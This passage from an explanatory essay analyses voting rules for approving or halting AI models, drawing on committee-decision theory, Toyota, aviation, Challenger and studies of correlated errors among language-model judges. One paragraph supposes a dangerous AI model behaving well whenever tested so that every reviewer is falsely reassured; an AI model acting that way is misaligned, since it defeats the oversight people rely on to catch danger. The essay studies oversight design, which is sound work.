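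A project can sensibly collect votes differently for releases and halts. Before a release, the model stays off while reviewers work, so asking them one at a time saves effort, and the only drawback is a later launch. For a halt, the project should ask everybody at once. A project that reuses its release form for halts, with signature boxes that people fill in one after another, would be using the slowest arrangement in the table.

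### False alarms add up

All the rules so far concern a single decision. A project decides on a release once, or a few times, but anyone who can halt a running model has a new chance to do so by mistake every day.

Suppose any one of five people can halt a model, and each has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any week. The chance of a week without a needless halt is 0.99⁵, or 95%, but the chance of a year without one is only 0.99²⁶⁰, or 7%. On average, there would be 2.6 false alarms a year. To keep the yearly chance of a needless halt below 10%, each person could raise a false alarm only about once in 47 years.

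Requiring two people to vote for a halt in the same week reduces the yearly chance of a false halt to about 5%, if their false alarms are independent. But repeated checks also help people notice real danger, and the two-vote rule reduces that benefit considerably. Suppose each person has only a 10% chance of spotting a subtle danger in any week. If one person can halt the model, the group stops it within four weeks 88% of the time. The figure falls to 29% if two people must spot the danger in the same week.

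Part of that loss comes from making the votes expire. A project could instead keep each alarm open until somebody has dealt with it, so that an alarm one person raised in March could combine with another person's in April. But false alarms would also combine, and unless somebody investigated and closed each alarm promptly, the project would operate nearly as it would under the one-person rule.

### Pause first, then confirm

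A project can reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by splitting the halt into two steps. Any one person can pause the model at once, and a committee must then confirm the halt or restart the model. One vote is enough for the pause because it is temporary, and the committee can take its time while the model is off.

Suppose the committee needs a day to meet. The five people above would then cause about 2.6 days of needless downtime a year. If a real danger arises once in ten years and somebody always notices it, there are 26 needless pauses for every warranted one. If the danger does £100,000 of harm an hour, the warranted pause prevents £2.4 million of harm before the committee meets. The arrangement makes financial sense if a day of the model's service is worth less than £2.4 million divided by 26, or about £92,000.

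The project must also decide whether the model restarts or stays off if the committee fails to reach a decision. As with standing and lapsing permissions, missing votes make the chosen default more likely.

If the committee never met, nobody has learned anything since the pause, so the odds are still 26 to 1 that the model is safe. Another day's pause still gives up a day of service to prevent £2.4 million of harm in the rare case that the model is unsafe, so if the pause was justified at first, it still is. A project that lets one person pause a model but restarts it automatically if nobody reviews the case needs another reason for the restart. One possible reason is that each extra day of an outage does more harm than the last, as when a hospital can manage without a model for a day but not for a week.

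A split vote is different because it carries information. Suppose the committee has five members who each err 20% of the time, and it needs four votes either to restart the model or to confirm the halt. If three members favour a restart and two oppose it, the odds that the model is safe rise from 26 to 1 to 104 to 1. If two favour it and three oppose it, the odds fall to 6.5 to 1. A tie-break that follows the majority would use this information, which a fixed default ignores.

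The default also affects who attends the meeting. Members who want the model running can get their way by staying away if a pause expires by itself, and the person who raised the alarm can do the same if it lasts until the committee lifts it. Both tactics are harder to use if the committee has deputies and a fixed meeting time. The project also needs a rule against repeated pauses, since one person who can pause the model again after every restart can effectively halt it for good. Requiring a second person to support another pause on the same grounds would be enough.

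Ontario's workplace safety law uses a version of the two steps. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work* describes what happens if a worker still has reasonable grounds to think a job is unsafe after the employer investigates. The worker stays in a safe place while a government inspector investigates and gives a written decision. Meanwhile, the employer may offer the job to somebody else, but must tell that person about the refusal. The default is therefore a compromise, because work can continue if somebody knowingly accepts the risk. That wouldn't suit an AI model that could harm people outside the project, because nobody could ask them all to accept the risk.

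### Toyota's cord

Toyota's production line, the usual example of letting one person stop everything, rarely stops at once. According to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), a worker who pulls the overhead cord turns on a yellow light and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving for perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, until the end of the current work cycle. If the leader and the worker fix the problem by then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps going, but otherwise it stops.

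The line stops by default, so a leader can't keep it going by staying away. Toyota also limits the disruption from each stop. Small stocks of part-built cars between segments of the line, worth at most about ten minutes of work, let the other segments continue. The line stops only between jobs, so nobody has to leave a task half finished and risk new mistakes.

An AI project could copy the short window if little harm is done during it. At £100,000 an hour, a 30-second delay costs about £830. The project would also need someone in the team leader's role to answer the alarm. Lean Blog describes hospitals that set up a "stop the line" scheme for patient safety but sent the alarms to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

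### How often people call a stop

People who are given the power to stop work may not use it. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, found that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord that lets them stop work 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

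Lean Blog adds an explanation from Jeffrey Liker, who has written books about Toyota's methods. Ford had created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord, but its finance department then told the plant it would compare the plant's costs with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and might abolish the role. Liker thinks the scheme would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

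The Toyota figure is uncertain too. Gemba Academy, a training firm, cites a virtual tour of the Kentucky plant that puts the number at 5,000 pulls a day, more than ten times as many. Workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts, and most pulls don't stop the line, so neither number is a count of stops. Neither source gives the share of pulls that were justified. Still, the gap between Toyota and Ford is so large that a difference in the number of problems is unlikely to explain it.

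Records are better in aviation, where pilots or air traffic control can call a *go-around* if an approach to landing looks unsafe. The aircraft then climbs away and tries again. *Analysing the Impact of Go-Around Occurrences at Large European Airports* (Figuet, Koelle and colleagues, 2023) used tracking data on 6.7 million landings at 20 airports and found an average of 3.1 go-arounds per 1,000 landings. A go-around typically took 11.5 to 16.5 minutes, depending on the airport. It disturbed other arrivals for up to an hour, but delayed each by less than two minutes.

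Crews still abandon landings much less often than their airlines' rules require. About 4% of approaches are *unstable*, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Airline policies call for a go-around in these cases, but Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that crews comply about 3% of the time. They also cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway, which found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

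If reviewers of an AI model behaved like these crews, a low halting threshold would help little. Suppose each of five reviewers recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time but acts on only 3% of the dangers they recognise. A rule that lets any one of them halt the model would then stop 11% of dangerous models, compared with 99.97% if they acted on every danger they recognised.

But landing from an unstable approach isn't always a mistake. Most such landings end safely, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots should go around only when landing is the riskier choice, and that the industry's guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Pilots told them the criteria were unrealistic.

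Britain's Civil Aviation Authority is stricter. Its *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that crews are continuing more of these approaches, and that an adverse event, most often a hard landing or a tail strike, is 80 to 100 times more likely when they do. It treats the go-around as the default and accepts that continuing may be safer only when the crew can identify a specific hazard that makes going around the greater risk. It also tells airlines never to penalise a pilot for going around.

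Rejected take-offs show the opposite mistake, stopping when it would have been safer to go on. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a pilot guide from the American aviation regulator, estimates that crews abandon one take-off in 3,000. By the end of 2003, roughly 143,000 rejected take-offs had led to 97 accidents or serious incidents in which the aircraft overran the runway. In about 52% of those cases, the aircraft could have continued and taken off. The *Takeoff Safety* slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, class only 18% of the 97 as unavoidable.

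The 52% covers only rejected take-offs that went badly, so it isn't the share of all rejected take-offs that were needless. It is better evidence about the timing of stops. Crews begin over 75% of rejected take-offs at 80 knots or less, and those almost never cause an accident. The overruns come mainly from the 2% that begin above 120 knots, when little runway remains. A crew can therefore stop for a minor warning early in the take-off roll, but needs a much better reason later.

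Canadian figures on work refusals come closest to giving a rate of justified stops. The *Canada Labour Code* (1985) lets a single employee refuse work on reasonable cause to believe that it is dangerous. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a government witness told legislators that 80% of refusals over ten years had ended in a finding of no danger. The witness was defending a proposal to change the legal definition of danger. But according to another answer on openparliament.ca, nobody had deemed those refusals illegitimate, and a worker can have good reason to fear a machine that an inspector later finds to be safe.

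A well-designed rule might also produce four unconfirmed refusals for each confirmed one. If losing an hour's work does much less than a quarter of the harm of an injury, the rule is working as intended. A project that judged its pause rule by the share of pauses its committee confirmed would discourage staff from pausing, moving them towards Ford's two pulls a week.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae's *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021) found that workers often decided to stop, but mostly to settle how to do the job rather than to prevent an accident. Written procedures rarely led to a stop. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping depends on the circumstances of the job as well as on the worker's willingness. For an AI project, those circumstances would include whether anything else can do the model's work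 while it is off.

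## When reviewers make the same mistakes

In the running example, a chain of five reviewers approves only 0.03% of dangerous models, because each reviewer has a separate 80% chance of spotting the danger. If all five rely on the same safety test, any danger the test misses gets past all of them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to cover this case and measures how often language models make the same mistakes.

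### Shared and private judgement

In the extended model, each reviewer gives a proposal a score for how bad it looks, and approves it if the score is below a cut-off. The score is

Z = √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε.

W is the part that all reviewers share, such as how reassuring their common test report looks, and ε is the part that differs from one reviewer to the next. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ sets how much weight each part gets. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from this curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With a cut-off of Φ⁻¹(p), each reviewer approves with probability p whatever ρ is. Changing ρ therefore affects how often reviewers are right or wrong together, but not how accurate each one is.

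For any one value of W, the reviewers are independent, and each approves with some probability q. A chain of n accepts with probability qⁿ, so its overall acceptance rate is the average of qⁿ over all values of W. Suppose q is 0 for half of the bad proposals and 0.4 for the other half, so that each reviewer approves 20% of them. A chain of two accepts none of the first half and 16% of the second, which is 8% overall. If the reviewers were independent overall, the chain would accept only 4%. The rate is higher because the second reviewer approves 40% of the bad proposals that the first approved, instead of 20%.

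Shared mistakes also make a polyarchy reject more good proposals. It rejects one only if every reviewer does, and some good proposals look bad to everybody. Li and Hai proved that both effects grow steadily with ρ. The table shows them for five reviewers with 20% error rates and a ρ of 0.6, close to what Li and Hai measured between language models.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released, ρ = 0 | Dangerous models released, ρ = 0.6 | Safe models held back, ρ = 0 | Safe models held back, ρ = 0.6 |
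|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.6% | 67% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 26% | 27% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 16% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 45% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

Unanimity now lets through more than a hundred times as many dangerous models as it would with independent reviewers. It also holds back fewer safe ones, because correlated reviewers more often approve together. As ρ approaches 1, every figure in the table approaches 20%, the error rate of a single reviewer. The same numbers apply to halting, so a rule that lets any one of five reviewers halt a model would miss 3.6% of dangerous models instead of 0.03%.

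Correlation also changes which rule is best. In the running example with the 200-fold loss, if reviewers' errors were independent, the best rule would be to require four approvals out of five, which would earn 63 per 100 models. With a ρ of 0.6, that rule loses 18, while requiring all five approvals earns 16. Five approvals then multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 15, instead of 1,024 with independent errors. At the 2,000-fold loss, requiring all five would be best if errors were independent and would earn 28, but with the same correlation it loses 308, so the project should release nothing on these reviewers' votes alone.

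### What a larger panel can't fix

With independent reviewers, a big enough majority is almost never wrong. With correlated ones, the private parts of the scores average out as the panel grows, but the shared part stays. In an unlimited panel, the share of reviewers who approve a good proposal is exactly q, so the majority is wrong whenever q is below one half. That happens when √ρ·W is above Φ⁻¹(p), where p is now one reviewer's accuracy, and its probability is

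Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

At 80% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. Dividing by √0.6, or 0.77, gives 1.09. A standard normal variable falls below −1.09 about 14% of the time, so a majority of infinitely many reviewers errs about 14% of the time. One reviewer errs 20% of the time, a majority of three 17% and a majority of five 16%. Going from one reviewer to five therefore achieves two thirds of the improvement possible from adding reviewers. A single reviewer who is right 90% of the time would make fewer mistakes than an infinite panel of these reviewers.

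Li and Hai proved that when ρ is above zero for both good and bad proposals, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate error, even as the number of reviewers grows without limit.

### When unanimous approval is a bad sign

Li and Hai let ρ, the correlation between reviewers' errors, differ between good and bad proposals. If ρ is the same for both, more approvals are always stronger evidence that a proposal is good. If reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter.

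In a hypothetical example, five reviewers use the same test. Each independently approves 80% of safe models. 5% of dangerous models have a flaw that the test can't detect, and all five reviewers approve those. Each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other dangerous models.

| Approvals out of five | Share of safe models | Share of dangerous models | Evidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
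| 5 | 33% | 5.0% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.6% | 67 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.9% | 4.2 |

A dissent here means the model probably doesn't have the undetectable flaw, since that flaw would have fooled the dissenter too. With a β of 10.5, four approvals out of five justify a release, but unanimous approval doesn't. No k-of-n rule can express this, and a project would be unwise to adopt it as a rule, because a reviewer who wanted the release could help secure it by voting against it. A more practical response to unanimous approval is to run a different kind of test before releasing the model.

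The reversal needs a marked difference between the correlation on good cases and the correlation on bad ones. When Li and Hai varied the two separately in their own model, the evidence did not rise steadily with the number of approvals in 38 of 162 combinations. In their measurements of real language models, the average correlation between models from different families was almost the same on good cases as on bad ones (about 0.58 and 0.60), although some pairs in fact-checking and truthfulness had clearly higher correlations on bad cases.

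Unanimity among language models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether the first implies the second, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. A unanimous verdict was still a good sign, since the panel as a whole was right only 72% of the time.

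### Twenty-eight language models as reviewers

Li and Hai's experiment comes closest to directly testing approval rules with correlated reviewers. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject four kinds of proposal: 400 claims with a sentence of evidence, 400 worked solutions to maths problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Half of the maths solutions contained one planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs had a small change that made them fail their official tests. Each model judged every item four times, once with no randomness in its output and three times with some, for 174,384 votes in all.

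Asking the same model again barely helped. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers from one model reduced the loss by only 0.001. Asking different models helped more, but the benefit varied widely. With reviewers who are 80% accurate, a majority vote of infinitely many would still have between 21% and 90% of a single reviewer's error rate, for correlations from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Increasing a real panel from 3 models to 25 cut the loss from majority voting by 11 to 21% on three of the tasks, but raised it slightly in maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

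Evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different families gives more independent opinions. On bad cases, Li and Hai found an average correlation of 0.48 within families and 0.60 across them, the opposite of what one would expect. But the two groups differed in ability and in the tasks they covered, and after adjusting for these the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of 21 model configurations judging labels for online shops, the correlation was higher within families (0.53) than across them (0.34). The most likely reason for the conflict is that some of the 21 configurations were the same model with different prompts, which is closer to Li and Hai's repeated answers than to different models from one maker.

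Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations helps choose a voting rule. They estimated every model's error rates and every pair's correlation from half the items, used these estimates to pick the best k for committees of three to nine, and measured the results on the other half. They used stakes ratios from 0.25 to 4. The loss is the share of good proposals rejected plus β times the share of bad ones accepted, multiplied by 100.

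| How the committee chose k | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best k, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best k, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Matching the threshold to the stakes, which already follows from Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 model, produced 82% of the total improvement, and including the correlations produced the other 18%. The second gain was small but reliably above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.33. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so those differences must often have had little effect.

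The 18% would probably be larger at higher stakes. In the example above, where β is 10.5 and ρ is 0.6, moving from a majority rule to the rule that would be best if errors were independent raises earnings from −80 to −18. Allowing for correlation raises them to 16, which turns the loss into a profit and accounts for 35% of the total gain.

### Stronger models, fewer votes

Li and Hai's ρ measures the correlation between the scores behind reviewers' votes, while other studies compute the ordinary correlation between two reviewers' mistakes. For reviewers with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37. If one reviewer misjudges a proposal, the next has a 50% chance of misjudging it too, compared with 20% if their mistakes were independent.

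A common formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), converts the ordinary correlation r among n reviewers into a number of *effective votes*. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, equivalent to 2.2 votes, and the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6. Under this formula, adding similar models to Kohli's panel could never raise it above 2.6 votes.

Better models don't seem to solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of models on 400 pairs of answers where people had marked the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their mistakes had a correlation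 of 0.20. Strong models from different companies were about as correlated as strong models from the same one. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each item made no difference, and training small models on preferences slightly lowered their correlation.

Strong and weak models, on the other hand, shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small models to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But this number is a poor guide to which panel to choose, because even a reviewer who guesses at random makes very independent mistakes. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models, with only 1.4 effective votes, were right 93.3% of the time.

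Kohli found that the best single model matched or beat the whole panel on all three sets of sentences. To benefit from this, a project would have to know in advance which model was best, but Qwen3-32B led on one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

Every item in these experiments had an answer known in advance. To estimate how often reviewers miss the same dangerous AI models, a project would need many models that all the reviewers had judged and that later proved dangerous or safe. Few projects will have them. The estimates also fail for the most careful reviewers, the kind a project would want. Li and Hai could not measure correlations for a reviewing model that approved fewer than 5% of the bad items, because it made too few mistakes to compare.

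The benchmarks also contain nothing that tries to pass the review. A planted arithmetic error stays on the page for any reviewer to find. If a dangerous AI model behaved well whenever it was tested, every reviewer who relied on the tests would be falsely reassured, and their errors on dangerous cases could be almost perfectly correlated, whatever the correlation on maths problems.

The models in the main experiment also answered in one word, while people reviewing a release may spend weeks on it. Extra thought may make errors more independent. When Li and Hai let eleven open models reason step by step, the correlations on bad items fell in all four tasks, though in maths the drop could have been due to chance. For the eight strongest models, there were too few usable pairs to tell whether the correlations fell.

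Hossain and colleagues have the most relevant data, from 300 pairs of answers in a dataset of safety preferences. The average accuracy of the three strong models from different companies fell to 71%, their correlation was 0.60, and their majority was right only 68% of the time, less often than the average member. Part of the fall could be due to disputable labels, since people often disagree about which of two answers is safer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 92% accuracy would hold for safety decisions.

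A project could get some evidence of its own by having its reviewers judge earlier models whose faults are now known, or versions with faults staff have added on purpose. This would measure shared blind spots only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

### Combining people and machines

If reviewers of one kind share mistakes, adding a reviewer of another kind should help more than adding another of the same kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this with people and machines in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

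This is a majority of three in which the machine has one vote and the second person votes only when needed. If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability

h² + 2h(1 − h)m.

When two people and a machine decide by majority, the decision is right if both people are right, or if one person and the machine are. If each of them is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority of three people. But it takes 1.32 people per case on average, while a majority of three people takes 2.32 even if the third votes only to break ties. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 92.8%, better than the machine alone or the majority of three people. Above a machine accuracy of about 94%, the majority is less accurate than the machine alone,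 because two people who are both wrong can overrule a machine that is right.

Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing datasets in which people and a machine had judged the same cases. Two were on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether a defendant would be arrested again. For each case, they went through the possible pairs of people, placing the machine's answer after the first person's and before the second's.

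The hybrid rule was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets. The difference ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets. The hybrid used 28 to 44% fewer human judgements, and it also beat majorities of 15 people. The main results overstate the hybrid's accuracy because they use the machine setting that was most accurate on the same data, but the differences held when Berger and colleagues chose the setting on some cases and tested it on others.

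The machine alone did better still in every dataset. In five of the six, people's judgements resembled each other's more than they resembled the machine's, which explains why replacing a person with a machine helped. But the machine was also accurate enough that the people mostly added errors. Berger and colleagues prefer the hybrid to full automation because a person approves every final decision, which matters for accountability and when a machine fails unexpectedly. Accuracy on these datasets doesn't settle whether they are right.

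A project can also use the machine to adjust the balance between the two errors. Most classifiers give a probability, and the user chooses the level at which it counts as a "yes". If the machine always returns "no", approval needs a "yes" from both people, as in a hierarchy of two. If it always returns "yes", either person's "yes" is enough, as in a polyarchy. Settings in between give intermediate results without adding people.

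Berger and colleagues combined judgements that people had already made alone, so no team worked under the rule. In a real office, the second person would know that a colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might vote differently as a result.

### Four levels of approval for Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had weakened the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Four levels of review had certified the shuttle as ready to fly.

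The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described four levels of review. Contractors certified their parts in writing at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them at Level III, then the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and a conference chaired by a senior headquarters official made the final review at Level I. NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger, but the whole chain of paperwork for the flight, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problems.

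NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage on an earlier flight, a formal constraint blocked further launches from July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Level III, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and officials at Levels I and II didn't know it existed. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them after discussion with NASA, and a Level III manager decided not to tell Level II. The temperature at launch was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

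The Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have refused if they had known all this. Formally, they were two more reviewers in the chain, but a reviewer who sees only the previous level's conclusion can hardly catch its mistakes. If each of four levels independently missed 20% of fatal faults, 0.16% would get past all four. If the top two levels only repeated the conclusion they were given, 4% would get through, 25 times as many.

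The waivers also show a weakness in the rule itself. The constraint made "don't launch" the default, but one person could lift it, so in effect it had a single reviewer.

### Structure or a drifting standard

The political scientist Larry Heimann explained such failures by how an organisation arranges its checks. Martin Landau, another political scientist, had argued that duplication can make government more reliable. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's idea to both kinds of error and used it to study NASA before and after the accident. A later book by Heimann compared NASA with the FDA, the American drug regulator, and examined the FDA's handling of new AIDS therapies. Both agencies can do harm by approving too much or too little.

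In Heimann's view, a dangerous launch suggests that NASA had too few effective checks in series for the risk involved, or let managers bypass them. The remedy is to add checks or to prevent any one person from waiving them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different explanation. According to Columbia Magazine, she first thought managers had broken rules under pressure, but learned from the original documents in the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Its idea of an acceptable risk had changed. Engineers found O-ring damage, made a repair and saw the next shuttle return safely, so they came to treat a certain amount of damage as normal. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance* and gives two causes that kept it going. The need to meet schedules and secure yearly funding discouraged long investigations of ambiguous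 problems. The top levels also depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, so reviewers ratified the groups' judgement each time.

Safe returns are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if every flight had a one-in-25 chance of destroying it, it would have had a 38% chance of surviving all 24. All levels saw the same run of successes, so all were likely to draw the same wrong conclusion.

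Vaughan and the Commission disagree about who knew what. The Commission found that Levels I and II did not know how serious the problem was, though Mulloy testified that he had told everyone. Vaughan holds that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage and its history, and that the question was how they defined the risk. Both accounts can be partly right, because an official can know that seals get damaged without knowing that a manager has waived a launch ban six times. But they lead to different remedies. Better reporting would have stopped the launch if the top officials lacked facts, but if they shared the engineers' standard, more reports of "acceptable" damage might have reassured them.

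In the correlated-error model, if five reviewers with a ρ of 0.6 must all approve a proposal, they pass 3.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a sixth reviewer with the same sources and standards cuts this only to 2.9%. Adding one whose errors are independent of theirs cuts it to 0.7%, although the chain then accepts 44% of good proposals instead of 52%. Heimann's advice to add a check in series is sound when the new reviewer's errors are independent. Vaughan's account explains why NASA kept getting reviewers with the same sources and standards.

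NASA added reviewers after the accident. Engineers who had attended only the lower-level reviews could take part in all of them, and astronauts joined the final review and signed the authorisation to launch. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after foam had struck its wing at launch. Vaughan, who worked on the official investigation, describes the same pattern, in which foam had come off on earlier flights, the shuttles had returned, and the reviews had accepted the foam loss.

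Columbia supports Vaughan, but it isn't a clean test of adding reviewers, because NASA left out the most important structural change. The Commission had asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each centre's safety staff still reported to that centre's director and were paid by the activities they checked. Heimann could fairly reply that NASA never built the independent check. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) describes organisations trapped in "cycles of failure", which fits an agency that lost two shuttles in similar ways.

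The two explanations largely agree on what an additional reviewer needs. NASA's internal safety staff couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but inspected too rarely to catch a problem that nobody had reported to it.

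## How reviewers change their votes when others also decide

So far, each reviewer has had a fixed p1 and p2, regardless of the rule or who else was voting. But real reviewers know the rule, so someone who expects a colleague to check a proposal again may let it through more easily, and someone whose signature is enough by itself may be slower to sign. In their published 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz note that an organisation's structure changes both how individual errors combine and the errors that individuals make.

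### Standards that fit the structure

In the 1985 version's model, each reviewer sees a noisy reading of a project's value and approves the project if the reading is above a cut-off, which the reviewer chooses to earn as much as possible. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers choose a stricter cut-off in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer knows that the second will check any approval, and the second knows that the first has already approved the project. In a polyarchy, nobody checks an approval, and the other reviewer has already turned down some of the projects that reach each reviewer, who can't tell which.

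Suppose a good project earns 1, a bad one loses 1, and 30 projects in 100 are good. A reviewer's reading of a project's value can be wrong by up to 2 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, so only a good project can produce a reading above 1. In a polyarchy of two firms, each does best to approve only readings above 1. It then accepts half the good projects it sees and no bad ones. If the two reviewers in a hierarchy share one cut-off, their best choice is −0.5, which means approving some projects that look like small losses. Each reviewer then approves 87.5% of the good projects and 37.5% of the bad ones.

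| Cut-off both reviewers use | Hierarchy earns per 100 projects | Polyarchy earns per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| −0.5 (lenient) | 13.1 | −13.1 |

With a fixed cut-off, the hierarchy does better in one row and the polyarchy in the other. When each arrangement uses its own best cut-off, the polyarchy does better, by 22.5 to 13.1, even though most projects are bad. A polyarchy can therefore do better in conditions that would favour a hierarchy if the cut-off were fixed.

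The example favours the polyarchy, though. It has a cut-off that no bad project can pass, which would not exist if errors followed a bell curve. It also assumes, as Sah and Stiglitz did, that the hierarchy's two reviewers use the same standard. If one forwarded every project that could be good and the other approved only readings above 1, the hierarchy would earn 15. That is still less than 22.5, and it is what the strict reviewer would earn alone.

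Independent firms also ignore the harm their rejections do to each other. Whenever one firm rejects a project, it worsens the mix of projects the other firm sees, so the standards that suit each firm need not be the ones that earn most in total. In the 1984 draft, Sah and Stiglitz call this a selection externality. Firms could label the projects they reject so that the next firm could apply a stricter standard to them, but somebody has to pay for the labels, and a firm gains little by warning its competitors.

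### Voting one's own judgement

In the 1988 article, each committee member has only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of a project. Sah and Stiglitz asked whether members would vote according to that impression or try to offset the others' errors. They found that it is best for members to follow their own impression, whatever the others do and whatever k is, as long as p1 is at least one half, p2 is at most one half, and at least one of them is not exactly one half.

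A member's vote changes the result only if exactly k − 1 of the others approve. In those cases, a member who follows their own impression accepts a good project with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2, while one who votes against it does so with probabilities 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. If p1 is above one half and p2 is below it, following the impression accepts more good projects and fewer bad ones. Nobody gains by switching, so everyone voting their own judgement is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no one person would want to depart. This holds even if members disagree somewhat about how common or costly bad projects are.

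But the proof compares only two ways of voting, with the impression or against it. A member could also ignore the impression and approve everything. Sah and Stiglitz dismiss this option in a footnote, because an organisation that chose its members' voting rules would do better to drop such a member and adjust k. That is a good argument for the organisation, but it doesn't apply to a single reviewer on a panel whose size and rule somebody else has already fixed.

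In the running example, five reviewers each approve 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and the stakes ratio β is 10.5. All five must approve, and four of them vote according to their own judgement. The table shows what the panel earns per 100 models for each way the fifth might vote.

| How the fifth reviewer votes | Panel earns |
|---|---|
| Against their own judgement | 6.5 |
| Their own judgement | 30.8 |
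| Approves everything | 37.3 |

Sah and Stiglitz's comparison covers the first two rows, and its conclusion is right for those. The third row does better than both. In it, a fifth reviewer approves everything, so a chain of five that was too long works as a chain of four.

### The vote that decides

The third row is an example of a general problem that *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) brought to the study of voting. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem states that a majority is more likely than any one person to pick the better of two options. Its proofs usually assume that people vote *sincerely*, for the option that their own information favours. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that it can be irrational for everyone to vote this way, even when they all want the same thing.

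A reviewer's vote changes the result only when the other votes split in one particular way. Each reviewer should therefore consider what that split would reveal about the model and vote as if it had happened. If all five reviewers must approve, a vote decides the result only when the other four have approved. A reviewer who thinks the model is dangerous should therefore weigh four approvals against their own judgement. Together, these multiply the odds that the model is safe by 64, well above the 10.5 needed to justify approval, so the reviewer should approve.

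Under a rule of four out of five, a doubter's vote decides the result only if three of the others approve and one refuses. Adding the doubter's own view gives three approvals and two rejections, which multiply the odds by only 4, so the doubter should refuse.

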